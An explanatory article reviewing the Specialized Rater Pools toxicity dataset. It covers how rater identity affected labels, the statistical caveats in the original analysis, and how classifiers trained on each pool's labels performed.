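# The Specialized Rater Pools dataset: how rater identity changes toxicity labels

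## What is the dataset, and how was it built?

The Specialized Rater Pools dataset is a public collection of 382,500 human ratings of news comments. Researchers at Google and at Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, released it in 2022 to find out whether people with different identities judge the same comments differently. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes how they made it. Three groups of paid raters each rated the same 25,500 comments for toxicity. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and one as neither.

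Under the dataset's working definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Because this depends on the comment's likely effect on a conversation, a politely worded falsehood is not necessarily toxic. Raters have to guess how people would react, and the definition doesn't specify which people.

### How ratings become a score

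A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect comments, pay people to label them, and turn the labels for each comment into a target number. Training then adjusts the program's internal weights until its outputs are close to those targets. The trained classifier can score comments that no one has rated, but its scores depend heavily on how the raters labeled the training comments.

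The usual target is a fraction. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives a plain example: if 7 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. Goyal and colleagues offered their raters four answers ("very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" and "not toxic") and computed the score within each pool as

score = (raters who answered "toxic" or "very toxic") ÷ (all raters in the pool who rated the comment).

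Five people from each pool rated each comment, so a pool's score can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. "Unsure" ratings count the same as "not toxic", and "very toxic" ratings count the same as "toxic".

To compare the pools, the researchers also averaged the answers, coded from −2 for "very toxic" to 1 for "not toxic". This average can disagree with the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic. Suppose two raters answer "very toxic" and three answer "not toxic". The fraction is 0.4, so most of the pool did not find the comment toxic. The average is (−2 − 2 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = −0.2, which is on the toxic side of zero.

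The best-known classifier discussed here is Perspective API, a public service that returns a toxicity score for text a website sends it. Jigsaw built it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, and the New York Times has used a moderation tool based on it to help human reviewers.

### The bias findings that prompted the study

By 2019 outside researchers had found that Perspective's mistakes affected some groups more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that markers of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, and that models trained on those datasets learned the correlation. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews this work, tweets in African American English and tweets by self-identified African Americans were up to twice as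 likely to be labeled "offensive". Perspective was also more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in the dialect. As *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) points out, when platforms act on such scores, moderation removes more of Black authors' speech than of other authors'.

In the same year, Alessandra Gomes, Dennys Antonialli and Thiago Dias Oliva of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, ran drag queens' tweets through Perspective. Goyal and colleagues report that they found non-toxic tweets by drag queens were more likely to score as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. The same three researchers published another paper in 2021, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports the result slightly more narrowly, stating only that a significant number of prominent American drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than white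 nationalists' accounts.

One possible cause is the raters. Outsiders may hear hostility in a phrase that is harmless within a group, or miss an insult that the people it targets know well. If most raters are outsiders, their mistakes end up in the labels and then in the classifier trained on them. Sap's team had prompted some raters to think about dialect and race before labelling. Goyal and colleagues wanted to recruit raters from the communities themselves, and expected each group's ratings of comments about itself to differ measurably from other people's.

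The raters are not the only possible source of bias, though. Lucas Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that a classifier can wrongly treat a word, such as the name of a group, as a sign of toxicity because the word appears too often in the abusive examples used to train it. Better raters would not fully fix this, since the problem is which comments the developers collected. The bias has also persisted. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) tested six scoring methods, including Perspective, and found bias against African American English in most of them.

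### Choosing the comments

According to *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), the comments were posted between 2015 and 2017 on Civil Comments, a commenting platform used by about 50 English-language news sites. The platform shut down in 2017, and its archive of about 2 million comments is now a public dataset under a CC0 licence, which waives copyright. The archive came with toxicity labels from an earlier round of crowdwork, in which nobody had grouped the raters by identity. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) report in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* that this round had 8,899 raters and that about 8% of the archive is toxic.

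Goyal and colleagues chose this archive because its comments often mention identities. They drew 8,500 comments that mention African Americans, 8,500 that mention LGBTQ people, and a neutral set of 8,500 that mention neither. They found the mentions by combining the archive's existing identity labels with machine learning models that detect such references. They excluded comments labelled for either group from the neutral set, but it could still include comments about other groups, such as Muslims or women. Only 22% of the archive carries identity labels, so the neutral set may also contain a few unlabelled mentions of African Americans or LGBTQ people.

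They also used Perspective to limit how much abuse the raters would see, so that people would not face too much hostility about their own identities. Of the sampled comments, 30% (7,650) had a Perspective score above 0.6, and the rest fell below it. The sample is still probably much more toxic than an ordinary comment thread, since the archive's own raters labeled only about 8% of its comments toxic, although a Perspective score and a human label are not the same measure. Percentages from this dataset should therefore not be read as rates for news comments in general.

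Goyal and colleagues concede that Perspective makes errors but argue that these do not otherwise affect the results, because no rater saw the scores. This seems right for comparisons between pools, since every pool rated the same comments. But the errors do affect which comments were included. If Perspective overscores harmless remarks about gay or Black people, it will have placed some of those remarks in the supposedly toxic 30%.

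### Recruiting and sorting the raters

An outside company recruited the raters. Goyal and colleagues asked for English speakers aged 18 to 35 living in the United States, and supplied a 50-question screening test. Candidates saw an explanation whenever they got a question wrong, and had to keep their accuracy at 75% or better. The company chose the most accurate of those who passed and sorted them into pools by how they described themselves.

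The test covered every kind of toxicity on the rating form, including attacks on identity, but it contained no ambiguous items about African Americans or LGBTQ people. The study was meant to let candidates differ on such items, and an answer key would have shown them a "right" view.

Goyal and colleagues admitted to the control pool only people who identify as neither African American nor LGBTQ, so the three pools did not overlap. Raters picked at random, as in ordinary crowdwork, would have included some members of both groups, and the study would then have compared each group partly with itself. Goyal and colleagues sometimes call the control raters "random", but they were not a random sample of Americans, given the age limit, the screening test and the exclusion of two groups.

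Some people are both African American and LGBTQ. The company placed each of them in one pool only, and Goyal and colleagues asked it to cap their numbers at 1.5 times the national share:

- In the LGBTQ pool, no more than 20.1% could also identify as African American, because African Americans made up 13.4% of the population (13.4 × 1.5 = 20.1).
- In the African American pool, no more than 6.75% could also identify as LGBTQ, because 4.5% of the population did (4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75).

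Goyal and colleagues also chose the first pool's name, "African American", deliberately. The term refers to a specific ethnicity within the wider Black community, and they thought people who call themselves African American were more likely to speak African American English, the dialect at issue in Sap's findings. They did not report testing whether the raters spoke it.

Each comment went to five raters from every pool, fifteen in all. The total follows directly:

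25,500 comments × 3 pools × 5 ratings = 382,500 ratings.

Goyal and colleagues mention "hundreds" of raters but give no exact number. The release on Kaggle, a site where researchers share datasets, includes every individual rating as well as the comments, so later users can choose their own way of combining the ratings.

### The rating form

A rating in this dataset is a completed form with five answers, so the 382,500 ratings hold about 1.9 million separate judgments.

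| Label | What the rater judged | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to drive people from the discussion | −2 very toxic, −1 toxic, 0 unsure, 1 not toxic |
| Identity attack | Negative or hateful towards someone because of their identity | −1 yes, 0 unsure, 1 no |
| Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative towards a person or group | −1 yes, 0 unsure, 1 no |
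| Profanity | Swearing, cursing or other obscene language | −1 yes, 0 unsure, 1 no |
| Threat | Intends pain, injury or violence against a person or group | −1 yes, 0 unsure, 1 no |

Lower numbers mean worse comments throughout. Goyal and colleagues reproduce the rating form, and a few of its details could affect the answers. The toxicity question came after the other four, so raters gave their overall verdict just after checking the comment for insults, threats and the rest. The instructions told raters who were in doubt to lean towards "yes" or "not sure", but only on the insult question. Raters could also tick a box for comments that were in a foreign language or otherwise incomprehensible, and the form gave "different dialect" as one example. That option is awkward in a study that grew out of complaints about how outsiders read African American English.

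### Pay, consent and privacy

Crowdwork of this kind often pays badly. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a survey that shares two authors with the rater pools study, cites a median wage of roughly $2 an hour on crowdwork platforms. Workers there usually count as independent contractors, and the US minimum wage does not apply. The survey also describes workers who must view disturbing material under agreements that forbid them to talk about it. The raters for this dataset were employees of the outside company, which assured Goyal and colleagues that it paid at least the local minimum wage. They could discuss the task with each other in a chatroom.

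Raters knew that their identity determined their pool. Goyal and colleagues also asked the company to tell raters that the work was for a study, since people who label data for a living might otherwise assume they were helping to build a product. The researchers received the ratings under pseudonyms, and only the company knew who the raters were.

### What the design can and cannot isolate

The raters in all three pools saw the same comments, filled in the same form and passed the same test, so differences in the material or instructions cannot explain a gap between the pools' labels. That leaves differences between the raters themselves, which include more than the identity in the pool's name.

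Pools recruited by identity may also differ in politics, gender, education or religion. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that raters vary in these ways within each pool, but the data provide little way to adjust for these differences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of datasets that record rater disagreement, lists pool membership as the only background information about these raters. For a toxicity dataset that Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, it lists gender, age, race, sexual orientation, education, politics, religion and more. Such traits can affect ratings a great deal. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and colleagues measured raters' attitudes as well as their identities. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. If the control pool were more conservative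 than the LGBTQ pool, part of any gap between their ratings would reflect politics.

How much this matters depends on the use. A company that wants to know what labels it would get by hiring LGBTQ raters can use the pool as it is, with the raters' politics included. But the dataset can't show whether being LGBTQ itself changes how a person reads a comment, because it can't separate that trait from the raters' politics.

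The screening test probably has the opposite effect, making the pools look more alike than the groups they come from. It removed candidates whose sense of toxicity differed from the researchers', taught the rest through its explanations, and favoured the top scorers. The test left out ambiguous items about the two groups, which limits this effect where it would have been strongest, but a rater's general idea of what counts as an insult surely carries over to comments about identity. Goyal and colleagues do not give pass rates for each group, so it is hard to tell whether the test removed more people from one than another. The age limit narrows the pools further by excluding anyone over 35, and older members of either group may well interpret some words differently.

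The sample selects comments that mention a group, whoever wrote them, whereas the findings about African American English and drag queens concerned how people in a group write. Goyal and colleagues meant the sample to represent discussion within the communities as well as about them, and they admit that the two are hard to tell apart in the data. News sites with a general readership probably supply far more discussion about the communities than within them. An argument about gay marriage under a newspaper article is very different from drag queens teasing each other on Twitter, and raters who agree about the first might disagree sharply about the second.

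## How differently did the three pools rate the same comments?

On average, the three pools rated the comments very similarly. Each specialized pool differed sharply from the control pool on about one comment in eight, but much of that disagreement could be due to chance, because only five raters from each pool rated each comment.

### Average differences

Goyal and colleagues compared the pools using ordinal logistic regression, a method for ordered answers, such as the four from "very toxic" to "not toxic". For each label, it gives an odds ratio between two pools. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance means odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. In the table, a ratio below 1 means control raters were less likely than the specialized pool to apply the label.

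| Label | Control compared with LGBTQ | Control compared with African American |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Nine of the ten ratios are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them if the model's assumptions hold. But each pool supplied 127,500 ratings, so even a tiny difference can be significant. If LGBTQ raters answered "toxic" in 100 of every 1,000 ratings, their odds would be 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 0.957 gives 0.106 for control raters, or about 96 "toxic" answers per 1,000 ratings.

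Raters from a targeted group were not always more sensitive than control raters. The regression found no clear difference between African American and control raters on toxicity, and African American raters were slightly less likely to call a comment an insult. The widest gaps are for threats, which are probably rare in news comments. If African American raters saw a threat in 2% of comments, a ratio of 0.714 would mean that control raters saw one in about 1.4%.

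An earlier study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, found a much larger gap for LGBTQ raters. It surveyed 17,280 people in the United States, each of whom rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds of a toxic rating by 1.64, with age, politics, religion and other traits held constant. The comparable figure from Goyal and colleagues, inverted to compare LGBTQ raters with control raters, is 1 ÷ 0.957, or about 1.04. If the chance of a toxic rating were 10%, the first ratio would raise it to about 15% and the second to 10.4%. Kumar and colleagues found a ratio of only 1.13 for belonging to a racial or ethnic minority.

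The choice of comments, the choice of participants, or both could explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues deliberately chose more of the comments on which people tend to disagree. Their participants included people over 35 and did not take a screening test like the one for the three pools.

### Disagreement on individual comments

Large differences can cancel out in an average if they run in both directions. Goyal and colleagues therefore calculated a mean difference for each comment by subtracting the control pool's average score from the specialized pool's. A negative number means the specialized pool found the comment more toxic. They counted a gap of 1 or more in either direction as high disagreement. On toxicity, the African American pool had high disagreement with the control pool on 12.4% of comments and the LGBTQ pool on 12.5%, or roughly 3,200 comments each. Similar numbers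 of these gaps ran in each direction.

High disagreement was less common for insults (8.5%) and identity attacks (about 6%), and it affected under 1% of comments for threats and profanity. The comparison is slightly skewed because the toxicity scale spans three points and the others span two, so a gap of 1 is easier to reach for toxicity.

One of the disputed comments reads "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called it toxic, and none of the five LGBTQ raters did. If those four answered "toxic" and everyone else answered "not toxic", the control average was −0.6 and the LGBTQ average was 1, a difference of 1.6. It is unclear why the control raters objected, but they may have read the comment as fear of gay people, or reacted to the word "gay" because it often appears in hostile comments.

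One commenter points out that a crime report failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims were white, and adds "Jus' sayin'." All five African American raters called this comment toxic, but no control rater did. It contains no slur, and taken literally it is a complaint about missing facts. The insinuation seems to be that black people are violent and that the press covers it up, which is easier to notice for someone who has heard it many times.

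Both examples come from the 100 comments with the widest gaps, so they aren't typical. One comment is also weak evidence about a group, because pools can differ by chance. If each rater had a 50% chance of calling any comment toxic, two identical pools would still split five to none on about 50 of the 25,500 comments.

### How much disagreement would chance produce?

To interpret the 12% figure, we need to know how often two pools drawn from the same group of people would differ by 1 or more. Goyal and colleagues do not report this, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose each rater in both pools has a 30% chance of answering "toxic" (−1) and otherwise answers "not toxic" (1). If *k* of a pool's five raters answer "toxic", the pool's average is 1 − 2*k*/5. The two averages then differ by 1 or more only if the counts differ by at least three, such as four against one, which would happen on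 about 8% of comments. The share would be about 11% if each rater had a 50% chance of answering "toxic", and about 1% if the chance were 10%.

So two pools with no real difference could come close to the observed 12% if people disagreed about most of the comments. That probably overstates the effect of chance, since many comments in the sample must have been harmless, and these lower the figure. "Very toxic" answers raise it by widening the gaps. Anyone could calculate a better baseline from the published ratings by randomly splitting each comment's ten ratings from two pools into two sets of five, then counting how often the sets differ by 1 or more.

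Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, used this kind of random regrouping on four other datasets. They concluded that reliably estimating how much a group accounts for disagreement takes up to about 20 raters per comment, four times as many as each pool had here. They still found effects of ethnicity in three of the four datasets, so group differences can remain even with a proper baseline.

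The same caution applies to the topics of the disputed comments. Goyal and colleagues found that 71% of high-disagreement comments mention an identity, compared with about 49% of comments on which the two pools' averages were exactly equal, and they take this as support for using specialized pools on such comments. But they had chosen two thirds of the sample because it mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people, so 71% is only slightly above the rate for the whole sample. The 49% is further from that rate. This may be because two averages are most likely to match exactly when all ten raters find a comment harmless, and a remark about local taxes is more likely to be harmless than an argument about race. Arguments about race may divide any two groups of people, including two halves of the control pool.

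### Problems with the regression

The research questions were about how each group rates comments about itself, but Goyal and colleagues report the regression only for all comments together. They chose only a third of those comments for mentioning the group in question, so the overall result could understate the effect on comments about that group. If LGBTQ raters differed from control raters only on the third about LGBTQ people, the ratio there would have to be roughly 0.88 to produce 0.957 overall (0.957³ ≈ 0.88). That would still be a much smaller difference than Kumar and colleagues found.

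The regression also treats the ratings as more independent than they are. A few hundred people produced all the ratings, so a typical rater judged hundreds of comments. If one rater is unusually lenient, all of that person's ratings lean the same way. A thousand ratings from one person therefore reveal much less about a group than one rating each from a thousand people. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem for ratings of chatbot conversations. Goyal and colleagues included rater and comment ID numbers in their model, but its overall tests have only three degrees of freedom, far too few to adjust for each rater separately.

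A multilevel model handles this by giving every rater and every comment an adjustment of their own:

log-odds of a toxic rating = overall level + pool effect + rater's strictness + comment's toxicity

The model also estimates how widely raters vary in strictness. If they vary a lot, a pool's average depends on which people the company happened to hire, and the model becomes less certain about the pool effect. As an invented example, suppose each pool had 100 raters whose strictness had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Chance in hiring alone would give the gap between two pools a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the LGBTQ toxicity ratio would then run from about 0.83 to 1.10, compared with the published 0.939 to 0.976. Of the ten ratios in the table, only the two for threats would remain clearly different from 1.

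Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, show that this can change real results. They fitted both kinds of model to the same sexism ratings of tweets. Women and people with master's degrees differed significantly from their comparison groups in the simpler model (p < 0.001), but not once the model included rater and tweet effects. Latino raters and raters living in Africa were still less likely to call a tweet sexist after those effects were included.

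Other researchers who allow for these effects have reached mixed conclusions. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analyzed four datasets of harmful language and found that broad traits such as age or gender rarely had an effect by themselves, and more often mattered in combination with each other, with the rater's attitudes or with particular wording. But *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that demographics and culture still helped to predict safety ratings after allowing for individual raters and items. Someone would have to refit the model to the rater pools data to learn which of its small ratios remain after allowing for these effects.

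The results also probably contain a misprint. In the comparison with African American raters, Goyal and colleagues give a test statistic of 13.92 for both profanity and threats. That value fits the profanity result, but the confidence interval for threats (0.684 to 0.745) implies a value of about 239. The threat result would be significant with either value.

It is harder to tell which pool is stricter. In the regression, control raters were slightly less likely than LGBTQ raters to call a comment toxic. But when two pools disagreed strongly, the control pool was more often the one that found the comment toxic, with an average rating below zero. The figures are 7.2% for the control pool against 4.5% for the African American pool, and 6.6% against 5.3% for the LGBTQ pool. Goyal and colleagues present these as percentages of the high-disagreement comments, but they appear to be percentages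 of all comments, because each pair adds up to only about 12%. As percentages of the high-disagreement comments, each pair should add up to nearly 100%, since a gap of 1 or more puts at least one pool's average below zero unless one average is exactly 1 and the other exactly 0.

The two results can both be true. The regression includes every rating, so LGBTQ raters could answer "toxic" slightly more often across thousands of comments with small gaps, even though the control pool gave the more toxic ratings on more of the comments with large gaps.

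A newer dataset, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), has a similar pattern for some groups. It contains ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, with three raters from the group concerned and three from outside it for each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, though with three raters a side some of this must again be chance. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic. An average over all eight groups would have obscured that difference, which is another reason to want separate results for each group in the rater pools data.

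### Agreement within and between the pools

Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, reanalyzed the dataset to compare agreement within each pool with agreement across pools. (They incorrectly state that the original study found both specialized pools saw more toxicity than the control pool. It did not find this for the African American pool.) They reduced every rating to toxic or not toxic, then measured inter-rater reliability, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reliability for toxicity was 0.240 in the control pool, 0.268 in the LGBTQ pool and 0.202 in the African American pool.

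These values are low, but Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, cite a range of 0.2 to 0.4 for toxicity ratings. They also devised the measure that Dutta and colleagues used across pools, cross-replication reliability or xRR. It considers only pairs of raters from different pools:

xRR = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Between the control and African American pools, xRR was 0.184. This doesn't prove that the pools differ, because people who disagree with their own colleagues will disagree with outsiders too. Wong and colleagues therefore divide xRR by the agreement inside the two pools, combined as a geometric mean:

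normalized xRR = 0.184 ÷ √(0.240 × 0.202) = 0.84

Normalized xRR is approximately the correlation that two pools' average scores would have if each pool had enough raters to remove the noise. A value of 1 would mean that one pool's ratings were effectively a repeat of the other's. The value was 0.82 for the control and LGBTQ pools and 0.80 for the African American and LGBTQ pools, so the pools seem to order the comments similarly but not identically.

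This is better evidence of a real difference than the 12% figure, since it allows for noise inside each pool. It also detects differences in opposite directions, which cancel out in an odds ratio. It isn't conclusive, because Dutta and colleagues give no confidence intervals and raters could discuss the task in a chatroom. If each pool had its own chatroom, some of the agreement inside the pools may have come from those conversations.

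Raters within the same pool also disagreed often. Two control raters disagreed about 76% as often as chance would predict (a reliability of 0.240), compared with about 80% for two African American raters and 82% for one rater from each of these two pools. These comparisons are approximate because the measures define chance slightly differently. Knowing a rater's pool would barely help predict their rating of a particular comment.

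How and when raters were hired may matter more than their identity. Dutta and colleagues compared the three pools with the crowdworkers who originally labeled the same comments. The control pool's normalized xRR with these earlier raters was 0.65, lower than its normalized xRR with either specialized pool. The three pools had the same recruiting company, screening test and instructions, and they worked years after the original crowd. Any of these could have made their ratings more alike.

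Differences between pools are easier to see in average scores, because averaging reduces the individual variation that hides them. A standard formula for the reliability of averages gives an estimated correlation of about 0.61 between the average scores of two separate sets of five control raters, and about 0.49 between those of five control raters and five African American raters. Developers train a classifier on thousands of such averages, so a difference that is barely visible between two individual raters could still affect the classifier's scores.

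## What happens to a classifier trained on one pool's labels?

Classifiers trained on different pools' labels give some comments very different scores, but it is less clear that a specialized pool's labels make a better classifier. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, the LGBTQ pool's labels improved results on two of three test sets, and the African American pool's labels did so on one.

### The experiment

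Goyal and colleagues trained three classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT first learns general patterns from a large amount of unlabeled text, in this case online conversations. Developers then train it on labeled examples of a particular task. The three classifiers differed only in which pool supplied the labels for this second step.

Each classifier was trained to predict the fraction of its pool who called a comment toxic. For the comment about fearing for gay family members, the target was 0.8 for the control classifier and 0 for the LGBTQ classifier.

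The researchers compared the classifiers with Perspective using AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff score for calling a comment toxic, which is convenient because websites choose different cutoffs.

There were three test sets. Researchers built the synthetic set by swapping words for different groups into sentence templates, so the template determines the right answer. HateCheck contains short, hand-written cases of hateful and non-hateful language. The third set contains real news comments from Civil Comments, with labels from the earlier crowdwork.

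| Test set | Control | LGBTQ | African American | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences (synthetic set) | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| Hand-written cases (HateCheck) | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.664 |
| News comments (Civil Comments) | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

Perspective came first on two of the sets, and Goyal and colleagues attribute this to its much larger training set. It may also have had an advantage on Civil Comments, because researchers at Jigsaw, which built Perspective, introduced those labels and used much the same definition of toxicity.

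### Can specialized labels make up for less data?

Goyal and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a small dataset from specialized raters can beat one trained on a larger dataset from randomly assigned raters. They cite results on HateCheck, where the LGBTQ classifier beat Perspective by 0.128. But the control classifier also beat Perspective, by 0.082, so nearly two thirds of that lead was achievable without specialized raters. The African American classifier did worse than the control classifier.

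The lead over Perspective probably has more to do with something all three classifiers share, possibly the choice of training comments. Two thirds of the training set mentions African Americans or LGBTQ people, and many of those comments are harmless, so the classifiers had plenty of examples in which a word like "gay" was not a sign of toxicity.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is also an odd test for a toxicity classifier, because it counts only abuse of a protected group as hateful. Its 3,728 cases fall into 29 categories, such as hate phrased as a question and slurs that a group has reclaimed. They cover women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. *HateCheck* labels "You make me sick" and "Death to all capitalists" non-hateful, so a toxicity classifier that correctly gives them high scores is marked wrong.

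This mismatch can't explain all of Perspective's low score. Only 127 of the 1,165 non-hateful cases are abuse of individuals or unprotected groups. A classifier that ranked those 127 randomly among the hateful cases, and everything else correctly, would still have an AUC of about 0.95.

Harmless sentences with hateful-looking wording are probably a bigger problem. Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020 using its "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than its toxicity score. It was 76.6% accurate overall, compared with 68.8% for labeling every case hateful. It was right on only 3.8% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" and 15.6% of sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

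The control classifier is a fairer comparison than Perspective because only the raters differ. Specialized labels raised the AUC relative to the control in three of the six comparisons and lowered it in the other three, and the average change was almost zero.

Goyal and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the comments, so even two classifiers trained on identical labels would differ a little. A gap of 0.001 on the synthetic set surely means nothing. The LGBTQ classifier's gain of 0.046 over the control classifier on HateCheck may well be real, but we can't tell without knowing how much repeated runs vary. Someone could check by training several classifiers on five ratings per comment, drawn at random from all fifteen. If their AUCs differed by as much as 0.046, chance could explain the gap without any effect of rater identity.

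### Harmless comments that name a group

An overall AUC can hide the fact that a classifier treats a group's name as a sign of toxicity, a mistake that helped prompt the study. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure of this called BPSN, short for "background positive, subgroup negative". It is an AUC calculated only on toxic comments that don't name the group and harmless comments that do. A value of 1 means every harmless comment naming the group scores below every toxic comment that doesn't name it. A low value means many harmless comments about the group score as high as real abuse, so a website using the classifier would probably remove some of them.

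Goyal and colleagues calculated BPSN on the synthetic set and found that the control classifier scored relatively badly on "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". Training on the LGBTQ pool's labels improved the scores for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly improved the score for "gay". Training on the African American pool's labels improved the score for "muslim" but worsened the scores for "gay" and "queer".

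| Word | LGBTQ classifier | African American classifier |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| queer | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| homosexual | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| muslim | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| black | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| african american | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The classifier trained on the African American pool's labels got 0.56 for "queer", close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. About 44% of the time, it scored a harmless sentence containing the word above a toxic sentence without it.

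This result is the study's best evidence that people's labels help with comments about their own group, since the answers in the synthetic set don't depend on any pool's opinion. The African American pool showed no matching benefit, but both specialized classifiers were already close to perfect on "black" and "african american", so this test could hardly have shown one. The results for "gay" and "queer" also suggest that raters from one minority are not automatically better judges of comments about another. Because overlap between the pools was capped, nearly all of the African American raters were outside the group those comments were about.

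### False negatives and false positives

One comment in the Civil Comments test data supports "the LGBT cause" and objects to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The control classifier scored it 0.520 and the LGBTQ classifier scored it 0.115. A website that hid every comment scoring above 0.5 would therefore hide this one only if it used the control classifier.

Goyal and colleagues took this example from the comments about gay people on which the two classifiers differed most. The LGBTQ classifier doesn't always look better on these comments. Another commenter asks how gay people doing what is "perfectly natural" for them could show a failure to love God. This comment seems to defend gay people, but the control classifier scored it 0.385 and the LGBTQ classifier scored it 0.733.

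The researchers define two kinds of error that a classifier trained only on the control pool's ratings may make. If the specialized pool finds a comment more toxic than the control pool does, the classifier may score it too low, which they call a false negative. If the specialized pool finds it less toxic, the classifier may score it too high, which they call a false positive. Both definitions assume that the specialized pool is right. If the control pool were right, training on the specialized pool's ratings would cause the errors instead.

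The assumption is easier to accept for some comments than for others. One of the researchers' examples is a comment claiming that white South Africans would rather die than share power. Four of the five control raters called it toxic and none of the African American raters did, so it is a potential false positive by the researchers' definition. But the comment attacks white people, and it isn't obvious why African American raters should decide whether it is toxic. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that people can be biased about their own communities, and they call for more research on what happens when pools disagree.

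They also observe that Perspective's scores are usually closer to the control pool's, and suggest that Perspective could benefit from specialized raters. Of the twelve comments they list, Perspective's score is closer to the control pool's for eight, closer to the specialized pool's for three, and exactly halfway for one. This is weak evidence, since they chose all twelve from the comments with the most extreme disagreement.

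### The test labels are also somebody's judgment

AUC is calculated as if the test labels were correct. Borkan and colleagues warn that their measures assume reliable labels, and that this assumption doesn't hold in every use. If LGBTQ raters disagree with the crowd that labeled Civil Comments, that disagreement would lower the AUC of even a classifier that had learned their judgments perfectly. The LGBTQ classifier's AUC of 0.869, the lowest on that set, could therefore mean either that it is a poor classifier or that it accurately reproduces the judgments of raters who disagree with the crowd.

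Of the ten people who checked HateCheck's labels, seven were white, two were Middle Eastern and one was of mixed ethnicity. None was American. They agreed almost perfectly, partly because Röttger and colleagues had left out subjects without a consensus, such as humor. The labels are therefore dependable, but HateCheck mostly contains cases where a rater's identity is unlikely to matter.

Goyal and colleagues want researchers to ask which models perform best "according to whom". Their data could help answer this question. They could have trained the classifiers on some of the comments and tested each classifier against each pool's ratings of the rest. The nine resulting AUCs would show whether the LGBTQ classifier predicts LGBTQ raters' judgments better than the control classifier does, but Goyal and colleagues report no such test.

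### ModelCitizens: a newer comparison

ModelCitizens, the 2025 dataset with raters from inside and outside each targeted group, comes closer to that test. Suvarna and colleagues started with 2,520 posts from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. They used the language model GPT-4o to write Reddit-style conversations around these posts, which added 4,302 items. The 828 raters judged how toxic each post would be to the group it was about, whereas the rater pools study asked about the effect on people in general.

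In posts about Jewish people, Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, outsiders tended to see harm that members of the group did not. This was not true of posts about Asian people, and the disagreements were more evenly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

Suvarna and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on different versions of the labels. They tested the trained models on 669 posts, using group members' ratings as the correct answers.

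| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' ratings | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both sides | 74.9% |
| Group members' ratings | 75.2% |

For comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 69.7% and Perspective 58.6%. Always answering "not toxic" would score about 60%, since about 40% of posts in the dataset are toxic.

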